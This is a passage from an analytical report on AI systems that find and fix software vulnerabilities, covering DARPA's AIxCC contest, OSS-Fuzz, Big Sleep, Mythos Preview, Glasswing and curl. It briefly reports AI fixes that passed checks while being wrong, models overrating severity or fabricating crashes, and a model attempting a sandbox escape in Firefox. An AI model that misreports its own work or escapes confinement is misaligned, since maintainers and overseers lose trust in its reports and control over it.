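The widely cited figure of $152 is the average cost per successful task, not per fixed flaw. Carney's slides define a success as any correct proof, fix, verdict on a warning, or bundle linking them. They put the teams' total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. The tallies in Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed. Duplicates probably explain the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

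A better estimate is a team's total spending divided by its number of correct fixes, which comes to roughly $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws and of failed attempts, but not the two years spent building the systems or the time of anyone who reviews the fixes. The figures are still low. DARPA compared its own figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bounty usually covers only the report, and the company still has to fix the flaw.

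The 45-minute average covers only the fixes that teams submitted, so it leaves out the 20 planted flaws that nobody fixed. It also doesn't measure whether the fixes were correct. When Zhang and colleagues had experts review the fixes from their laboratory test, 38 percent of those from Claude Code and 46 percent of those from the simpler agent were wrong, although every one had passed all the automatic checks. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another, changed what the program did, or added a new bug.

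The best systems did better because they checked each fix against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the repaired program again, or had a model criticize the fix. Even so, about 16 percent of Team Atlanta's counted fixes and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, a largely academic team, got all 11 of its fixes right but submitted far fewer than the leaders. More than two thirds of the fixes from Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks.

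These error rates weaken one argument in the defender's favor, that a developer testing a program gets as clear a signal as an attacker does. A program that no longer crashes is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, and a fix that only looks right may be worse than none if the developer stops looking. Somebody still has to read the fix, and Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC thinks this kind of human judgment slows defenders down.

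The rates are probably out of date. The teams relied on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and the laboratory test used the even older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as much better at both finding and repairing flaws.

### A contest without attackers

In the terms of the previous section, p was 86 percent for the seven systems together and at most 68 percent for the best one alone, far above the 2 percent of the sparse-search example. But planted flaws are not a fair sample of natural ones. Every planted flaw was within reach of a harness, so somebody had already marked the parts of the program worth testing. DARPA also set five tasks without harnesses but did not score them. In Wireshark and two other projects, the organizers deliberately made most of the flaws easy to find so they could test repair. The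 systems also always had the source code, which is realistic for open-source software but not for closed-source software.

No team played the attacker, so the contest could not show whether defenders would have found and fixed a flaw before somebody exploited it. A proof of vulnerability shows that a flaw exists, but turning it into an exploit can take much more work. The contest also didn't require anybody to install the fixes. For Log4j, installing the fix took much longer than writing it, so a system that repaired the code in 45 minutes would have saved little time.

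The contest showed that a single automatic system can find and repair flaws in the same run, at a cost a small company could afford. Finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, while repairing them is of little use to an attacker. Anyone can get all seven systems from DARPA's public archive, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt them for attack.

### Flaws in real software

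The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, six in C and 12 in Java, and every team found at least one. The teams supplied 11 fixes, all for Java flaws. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them with fixes. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues while preparing reports for the projects' maintainers.

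Not all of the 27 were security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect errors when the library processes a file, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a flaw there. Other issues had disappeared before the engineers got to them because the projects had changed the code. Woeste thinks this is likely because the teams had given their harnesses to some projects, whose own fuzzing then found the same bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already caught one of the issues, and the maintainers of another project had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time as the contest systems. In these few cases, defenders with similar tools found the same flaws, as the optimistic models assume.

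DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, with up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the end of that program in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. Some teams also published their own results, which may overlap with the 83. Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of them when Woeste wrote.

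FuzzingBrain published the most detailed figures. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects. It rated 22 of them high or critical and said its rate of false reports was below 5 percent. By February, maintainers had confirmed 43 of the 62 and fixed 36. Some projects shipped a fix within days, while others had acknowledged a flaw but not yet fixed it.

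## Fuzzing with language models and Google's Big Sleep

All seven contest systems ran fuzzers. Most of the 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain later reported in real software came from its work on harnesses at OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI bug finding, because it is automatic and both attackers and defenders can use it. If fuzzing helped defenders more, AI might do the same.

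### OSS-Fuzz and the code it missed

Fuzzing dates from the early 1990s, when Miller and colleagues fed random input to 88 programs and crashed more than 24 percent of them (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026, *Raise or Check*). Modern fuzzers track which lines of code each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reach new code. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing.

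Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016. Maintainers or outside volunteers supply the harnesses, and Google builds and fuzzes the current version of each program, usually once a day. Each bug report stays private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days pass. After five months, the service covered 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them possible vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*). By August 2025, it covered 1,320 projects.

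Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs and found that people rarely requested CVE numbers for the vulnerabilities among them. Studies that count CVEs therefore understate how many vulnerabilities fuzzing has found.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), by Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, covers 878 projects that had each been on OSS-Fuzz for at least a year. The first fuzzing session found a bug in about 36 percent of the projects, and the second in 20 percent. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5 percent, and it then settled near 2 percent. Nearly all projects run one session a day, so an average project still has about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

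Many of the bugs found early must have been in the code before fuzzing began, and anyone else with a fuzzer could have found them. The bugs found later are consistent with programmers continuing to add new ones, though fuzzers also reach more of the old code over time.

Keller and Meyers (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz*, traced bugs from 44,102 public OSS-Fuzz reports. The median bug lifespan was 324 days, but developers took a median of only two days to fix a bug once it was discovered. An attacker could have found a typical bug first during most of those 324 days. The two-day figure also excludes the patch gap, the time a fix takes to reach users.

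A fuzzer can only test code that some harness reaches. Google (2023) put average coverage at about 30 percent of a project's code. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* shows that coverage varies widely between projects. It was 93 percent for the compression library bzip2 but 19 percent for the multimedia software GStreamer, which had two active harnesses. In December 2024, after GStreamer had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The same researcher found a critical flaw in a library that came with Ubuntu's default document viewer on millions of systems. OSS-Fuzz tested other libraries that the viewer used, but not that one.

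Harnesses can also stop working without anyone noticing. Fuzzing of the data-transfer tool curl was ineffective for about a year, until early 2024, because some of its harnesses no longer built. Such failures are not typical. Görz and colleagues tracked 342 projects and found that coverage fell only slightly on average when nobody updated the harnesses. But few projects had coverage above 50 percent, even though Google pays rewards for reaching it. When FuzzingBrain repaired some broken harnesses in 2026, it found a minor 25-year-old flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

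### Did fuzzing help defenders more?

Anthropic's researchers cited this history when they announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that early fears that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster proved correct, but that fuzzers later became a critical part of defense. They expect language models to become similarly important to defense in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short run if AI companies release the models carelessly.

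The record of OSS-Fuzz supports part of this argument. Developers have fixed thousands of flaws that an attacker with an ordinary fuzzer could have found. Continuous fuzzing also found bugs that occasional searches had missed. In his *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding the two image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Both had already been widely fuzzed and audited, and one experienced researcher thought the easy bugs were gone. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours, and eventually found more than 425. Few attackers would have had a reason to search so many programs every day for years, and Google paid for the defenders to do it.

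But these are all counts of what defenders found. Nobody knows how many of the 13,000 vulnerabilities attackers had also found or would have found, so Eric Rescorla's objection from 2005 still applies.

Critics can also reply that fuzzing sent attackers elsewhere. Chauvin says that attackers avoid code that defenders are known to fuzz, and there is some evidence that they have had other options. According to a Google Cloud review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Chinese state-backed groups continued to focus on security appliances and devices at the edge of a network. Many of these are closed commercial products, which OSS-Fuzz doesn't cover. Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for zero-days, noted that attackers also kept using close variants of flaws that developers had already fixed, and that fuzzing was not catching these variants.

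Neither observation shows that fuzzing caused the move. Network edge devices are attractive targets anyway, because they face the internet and can give an intruder a way into everything behind them. If attackers did move, fuzzing at least made their old targets harder to exploit. Whether it made people safer overall depends on how much harder the new targets were to break into, which the OSS-Fuzz data don't measure. The precedent is good evidence that defenders can clean up code they search constantly, but weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders across all software.

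Fuzzing is also an imperfect guide to AI. A fuzzer leaves the attacker to write the exploit. If a language model can write it too, it offers attackers more than fuzzing did. But models can also help defenders search the code that fuzzing missed, which would leave attackers fewer bugs to exploit.

### Language models write the harnesses

OSS-Fuzz missed so much code mainly because writing harnesses takes time, and many maintainers are volunteers. In August 2023, Google reported an experiment in which a language model wrote the harnesses. One tool picked poorly covered code, the model wrote a harness for it, and the system compiled and ran the result. If the harness didn't compile, the model received the error messages and tried again.

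Coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage went from 38 to 69 percent. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match that gain, or several years for all the projects on OSS-Fuzz. In OpenSSL, a model-written harness rediscovered a 2022 vulnerability in code that fuzzing had not previously reached. Google published the system's code in January 2024, which made it available to attackers as well.

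By November 2024, Google (2024) could automatically add coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January. This added more than 370,000 lines of covered code, or about 1,400 per project. The new harnesses had found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The most important was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google thought that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. OpenSSL's developers published a fix a month after Google's report. Another vulnerability was in a function of the cJSON library that already had a human-written harness. Coverage is an imperfect measure because a line of code can run many times without meeting the conditions that make it fail.

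The 26 vulnerabilities took a year and a half of work and are few next to the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then. But earlier fuzzing had removed the easier flaws from these projects, so each find was worth more than an average one. According to SC Media, all 26 came from harnesses written by code-bison, a Google model that predates Gemini. That model was weak by later standards, so the count is a poor guide to what current models could find in the same way. The May 2025 total of 13,000 doesn't separate the finds of AI-written harnesses from the rest.

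Since July 2026, Google has also used AI to fix flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. In *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), Kilian and Ingram introduced a service for C and C++ projects in which CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, looks for the cause of a flaw and drafts a fix. Google sends no AI-written fixes to projects that restrict them, and during the trial period its engineers review every fix before sending it. The wrong fixes in the DARPA contest showed the value of that review. Kilian and Ingram do not report how many fixes maintainers have accepted.

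Google still relies on fuzzing because AI agents that search code by themselves often produce many false reports, and running the best models continuously over a large program costs more than most open-source projects can afford. OSS-Fuzz is free to the projects and almost never raises a false alarm. The cost of running AI models is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because defenders have to search every new version of a program.

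### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Google's other project gives a language model tools for security research and has it study a program's code directly. Google Project Zero began this in 2024 as Project Naptime, which beat the previous best results on a Meta benchmark of security skills. Naptime then grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. A main motive for Big Sleep was that attackers kept using variants of old flaws.

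Big Sleep's first find in real software was a flaw in the database engine SQLite. Team Atlanta had found a different SQLite flaw at the DARPA contest earlier that year, and this gave the Big Sleep team the idea of looking there. They reported the new flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached an official release. No user was ever exposed. The team believed that this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. (A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't.)

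OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw because its harness left out the part of SQLite that contained it. The team then ran a fuzzer that included that part for 150 hours of processor time, and it still found nothing. But they cautioned that this fuzzer works poorly on programs that read text commands, as SQLite does, and that a fuzzer built for a specific program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The find shows that an AI agent could catch something that years of routine fuzzing had missed, but not that AI was the better tool overall in 2024.

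### The SQLite flaw that attackers were said to know

The second SQLite case is better known because Google said it had stopped an attack. In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* (2025) that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw that was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop a vulnerability from being exploited in a real attack.

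According to a spokesperson in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed the few clues it had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Two days after Walker's announcement, Sandra Joyce (2025), who heads the group, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

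Outsiders can confirm only some of this. The flaw is real, and SQLite's developers released a fix in late June. Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues had been, and it refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. SecurityWeek noted in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* that CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities listed no SQLite flaws at the time, and that there seemed to be no reports of attackers ever using one. That makes the planned attack a little surprising but doesn't contradict Google's account, because the flaw would be missing from the catalog whether Google had stopped an attack or nobody had planned one.

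Google has an ordinary reason for secrecy, since publishing the clues could show the attackers how Google noticed them. It also has a commercial interest in the story, which it released as part of its publicity for the summer's security conferences. Google is the only source for the claims that attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it.

If Google's account is entirely accurate, the case is a clear example of the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds that the optimistic models rely on. But those models depend on how often the overlap occurs when defenders search without help. Here, tracking the attackers had given the defenders clues about which flaw to look for, so this one success can't be used to estimate the overlap.

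Google also hasn't tested how its researchers would have done without Big Sleep. They might have found the flaw a few days later, or not in time. Joyce thought that speed and accuracy had made the difference, which is plausible given how little the clues seem to have revealed.

It is also unclear how completely the fix ended the threat. Many other programs include a copy of SQLite, so their makers had to update as well, as with Log4j. Once public, the flaw was an N-day that attackers could still exploit in programs that had not been updated. Neither Walker nor Joyce mentions this risk. The case is best read as a credible report that AI helped defenders once, in an unusually favorable situation where they already knew something was wrong.

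### Later finds

Google later published a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in a large-scale run. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security and one of Bruce Schneier's co-authors on the forecast about autonomous AI hacking, announced them. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they were in widely used software such as an image converter, a multimedia framework, printer filters and the database Redis, and their possible impact ranged from low to high.

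The list extends Big Sleep's finds beyond SQLite, but it doesn't include a success rate. Estimating one would require knowing how many programs Big Sleep searched, how many of its reports were wrong and what the search cost. The list also doesn't show whether attackers knew of any of the 20.

Google's more recent *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes bugs that Big Sleep found in 2025 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code. It gives no overall total for Big Sleep, which is now one of several tools. Big Sleep and CodeMender check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours, and in May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users.

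Unlike these 20 flaws, the 20 that Google published earlier were in software that people were already using. Chauvin expects AI to help defenders most by catching flaws before release, so that they never reach users. To measure the effect, Google would also need to know how many new flaws got past the checks. According to the same announcement, a separate AI system that Google built in early 2026 to search Chrome's existing code found a flaw that had been there for more than 13 years.

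## Scanning Firefox, Chrome and open-source code in 2026

Before 2026, AI systems found flaws in real software a few at a time. Google's AI-written harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities in a year and a half, and Big Sleep's first published batch had 20. In the spring of 2026, AI systems found hundreds of flaws in single programs. Checking the reports and writing the fixes became the slow part, and developers struggled to keep up.

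### Firefox

In 2025, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*.

AI models found most of the Firefox flaws fixed in April. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available Anthropic model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

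The jump from 22 to 271 does not measure only the difference between the two models, because Mozilla also changed its method. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the change. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be useful. After fixing the first flaws that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built a system in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and discards the flaw if the test does not confirm it. Mozilla then ran many copies at once, each on a different file. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many unknown flaws. The research group Epoch AI has also pointed out that spending on such searches surged under Project Glasswing.

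Apart from the 271, the April total included 41 flaws that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing each found about a third of the 111. The outside reports and the older techniques together account for nearly 80 flaws, still more than three times the 2025 monthly average, though the outsiders were probably using AI too.

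Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that an attacker could take over the computer. Firefox runs websites in isolated compartments, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash without trying to write an exploit. At most 180 of the flaws would therefore have been much use to an attacker by themselves. Mozilla also found that the model had repeatedly failed to escape a compartment by one route, because an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked it.

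More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla had the staff to do this and control over its own releases, which many projects lack.

### Chrome and OpenSSL

Google's Chrome team fixed 1,072 security flaws in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions together. Google does not break the total down by severity, age or who found the flaws, so it is weaker evidence than Mozilla's. But it shows that the surge was not limited to Firefox or to Anthropic's models, since Google searched with its own Gemini model and several others. Google runs the models over the same code repeatedly, partly because a second run can find flaws that the first one missed.

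In the third case, a small security company called AISLE used its AI system to find twelve flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL's developers disclosed them in January 2026, more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Years of fuzzing had already covered much of OpenSSL. Twelve is far fewer than the browser totals, but the result shows that a small company could do this kind of search without access to a restricted model. Attackers could presumably do the same.

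### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, most of them companies whose software many others depend on. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it put a successor model, Mythos 5, into its commercial code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October it had merged Glasswing with its program for security professionals (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

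Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the partners fix their own products without publishing every flaw.

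Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, and it publishes its counts. The May figures below come from the update and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the latest version of the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
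| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is anything that Claude flagged before a person looked at it. Anthropic pays six security firms to try to reproduce the candidates and rate them. By November the firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. They had checked only about 17 percent of all candidates, and the sample was not random because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed flaws also include some that somebody else had already reported and some that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

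Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, the firms had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real, but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3 percent there.

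Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers by November. It says it has not yet reported many real flaws because it and the firms lack the capacity. Until it does, anyone else who finds one of those flaws has a zero-day. Anthropic reported another 3,225 flaws without a check by the firms, sometimes because maintainers had asked for this.

### The dispute over the fixes

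Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. In May, Anthropic explained the low patch count by saying that many reports were recent, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were already overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they were fixing their own code.

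The harshest assessment came in November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. Garrity, who also wrote the November assessment, had recorded 421 on that wider measure in September, so the number of patches rose by 208 in two months, not 15. Anthropic sells the models, and Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement.

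In the corrected figures, about seven in eight reported flaws still have no known patch. Some of these flaws will turn out to be trivial, and many of the reports were only weeks old. But attackers can still exploit a flaw that a maintainer knows about and hasn't fixed, so these figures are poor evidence that Glasswing has made open-source software safer so far.

### What the reports cost curl

The best record of how this affects maintainers comes from curl, a data-transfer tool used in billions of devices. It has about 176,000 lines of code and a small group of maintainers led by Daniel Stenberg. At first, the problem was fabricated reports. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Such reports take seconds to generate and much longer to disprove. On February 1, 2026, curl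 stopped paying rewards for reports to give people less reason to send them.

AI was also helping the project. Over eight to ten months, curl's maintainers had scanned the code with three AI tools, including AISLE's, and fixed between 200 and 300 bugs as a result. At least a dozen were probably vulnerabilities. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on the code for the project, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the security team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three described behavior that curl's documentation already covers, and the fifth was a bug without security consequences. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms.

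Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model was mainly marketing, and that it was not noticeably better at finding flaws than earlier tools. His evidence came from one heavily checked program, as he acknowledged, and earlier tools had already found its easier flaws. He still thought that all recent models were good at finding flaws, and that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

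By the autumn, the reports were mostly accurate, which made them harder to cope with. A maintainer can dismiss an invented crash, but has to understand an accurate report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, which takes hours or days. In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for a while, Stenberg told subscribers to his weekly letter. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answered people who advised him to ignore AI-generated reports, writing that leaving a real flaw unfixed because an AI found it would betray curl's users.

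In early November, curl received its first results from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that projects can join. One automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

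These verdicts help explain why maintainers complain even though Anthropic reports a 94 percent success rate. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) described a real problem in the code, but only 11 percent described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Whether a bug is dangerous depends on how people use the program and which inputs it is supposed to trust, which an outside reviewer may not know. Stenberg said that users had never run into most of these bugs and that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

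### How projects have adapted

Chrome's team has automated much of the checking of bug reports. By March 2026, it had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025, and sorting each one by hand took from five minutes to half an hour or more. Now a system that combines fixed rules with AI discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug on the affected versions, works out when the flaw entered the code and how severe it is, and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours of work a month. AI agents then draft several possible fixes for most flaws, another agent criticizes them, and a developer reviews the result.

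Google and Mozilla have also changed their bug bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google now steers researchers toward flaws that its own tools miss. Mozilla requires a simple test that reproduces the flaw. It also gives its own tools seven days to find a flaw before outsiders can claim a reward. Outsiders had sometimes been reporting flaws before the tools found them.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public page, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Serious flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called the change a survival strategy for maintainers at "the brink of what we can muster". The drawback is that attackers can read about the minor flaws before they are fixed.

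Automation will help curl less than it helps Chrome. A machine can check whether a test crashes a browser, but most of curl's work is deciding whether a genuine bug matters, and Stenberg's slides describe AI as "still weak at understanding security context". Google tries to supply that context by having developers write down which parts of Chrome trust which inputs. Curl's volunteers would have to find time to do the same. Some money is available for this, including Anthropic's fund and $12.5 million from Google and other donors for Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source maintainers. But the pressure on volunteers may also grow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, compared with its usual 90 days in May 2026.

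### Do different searchers find the same flaws?

The optimistic models depend on attackers and defenders finding the same flaws, and the 2026 reports offer some evidence that independent searchers do. Mozilla's bounty researchers and its in-house tools competed to find the same bugs. Several people run the same tools on curl's code, and Stenberg counts the resulting duplicate reports among the project's main burdens. According to VulnCheck, AISLE found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

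The largest figure comes from the ledger, where the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November, reaching about 23 percent of all entries. That would be somewhat more than the 15 to 20 percent a year that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017. But such a sudden jump suggests that Anthropic changed how it labels entries or cleared a backlog. Some duplicates may also be flaws that Claude reported twice. At most, the figure suggests that rediscovery is now at least as common as in 2017.

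All of these searchers were defenders, and many examined the same famous programs, while attackers can look elsewhere.

### Are the old flaws running out?

Mozilla has the most hopeful answer. In its April post, it argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. It reasoned that Mythos Preview had matched expert human researchers on every type of flaw and had found nothing that an expert could not have found. If so, there is no further class of flaws that only a later model could find. About two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the defects.

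Most of Firefox's 423 fixes in April 2026 must have been for old flaws, because its programmers did not suddenly start making twenty times as many mistakes. Mozilla published examples that were 15 and 20 years old, and Chrome had one that was more than 13 years old. Fixing an old flaw correctly is a lasting gain, but programmers keep adding new ones. If the old flaws are running out, the monthly number of fixes should eventually fall back toward the rate at which programmers add flaws, even as the models improve. A few record months can't show whether this is happening, because a large number of fixes could come when few old flaws remain or when many do.

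Chauvin makes a firmer prediction, guessing that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If the share in Firefox were 75 percent, the 180 high-severity flaws found there would mean that at least 60 more remained. Finding several hundred more old flaws of that severity would be evidence against the guess.

By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. It had published 188 in its whole history up to May. The May scan found only one, and Stenberg wrote then that new flaws were slowly getting harder to find, but the scan clearly left many undiscovered. Most of the 81 were not the kind of error that fuzzing catches best, and only 14 would probably have been avoided in a programming language that prevents memory errors.

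Part of Chauvin's position remains defensible because his guess concerns only severe flaws. The November scan of curl found nothing above low severity, and the thirteen confirmed flaws waiting in late October were due to go on the public page where curl now lists minor flaws. A program can run short of serious flaws and still have plenty of small ones. But curl is a weak test of the guess, since it probably had few serious flaws to begin with.

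OpenSSL offers a little evidence on the other side. After AISLE found twelve flaws in it, Anthropic published another, which Anthropic's dashboard lists as critical. One thorough AI search had therefore missed an important flaw, although one flaw is weak evidence of what share remains.

The best test would be to run a later model over the code that Mythos Preview has already searched. Later models do seem to be better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported an improvement when it released Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Its count of candidates also grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, after growing by only about 3,000 between May and September. But the total combines all of Anthropic's models and all the projects they searched, so the growth could come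 from scans of projects that nobody had searched before. It would be evidence against Chauvin only if it came from better models finding more in code that had already been searched.

### New flaws from new code

There is less evidence about how many vulnerabilities new code adds. Chrome's checks on new code stopped more than 20 in May 2026, compared with the 1,072 fixes in two versions. This suggests that old vulnerabilities were a much larger problem than new ones in mid-2026, but Google can't count the flaws that its checks missed, so the total number in new code is unknown.

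Google also describes code that is safe by itself until a change elsewhere in the program turns it into a critical vulnerability. Scanning the code before that change would not have caught the problem. Google therefore thinks that periodic scans of the whole program cannot keep up with Chrome's pace of development, and that AI has to check each change along with the surrounding code. Mozilla planned to check changes to Firefox the same way.

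Even curl, a far smaller program, merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn. Mozilla sees a further risk in AI-written code. If programs grow too complex for people to understand, their flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. Programs would then contain flaws that even an expert human researcher, the standard Mozilla used for comparison in April, could not find.

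## Experiments in which AI writes exploits

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to work out how to use it to break in. A browser flaw, for example, often first appears as a crash, which the attacker must turn into control of the victim's machine. Modern programs contain protections meant to prevent this, and few people have the expertise to get past them. For years, the shortage of such experts gave users some time to install updates.

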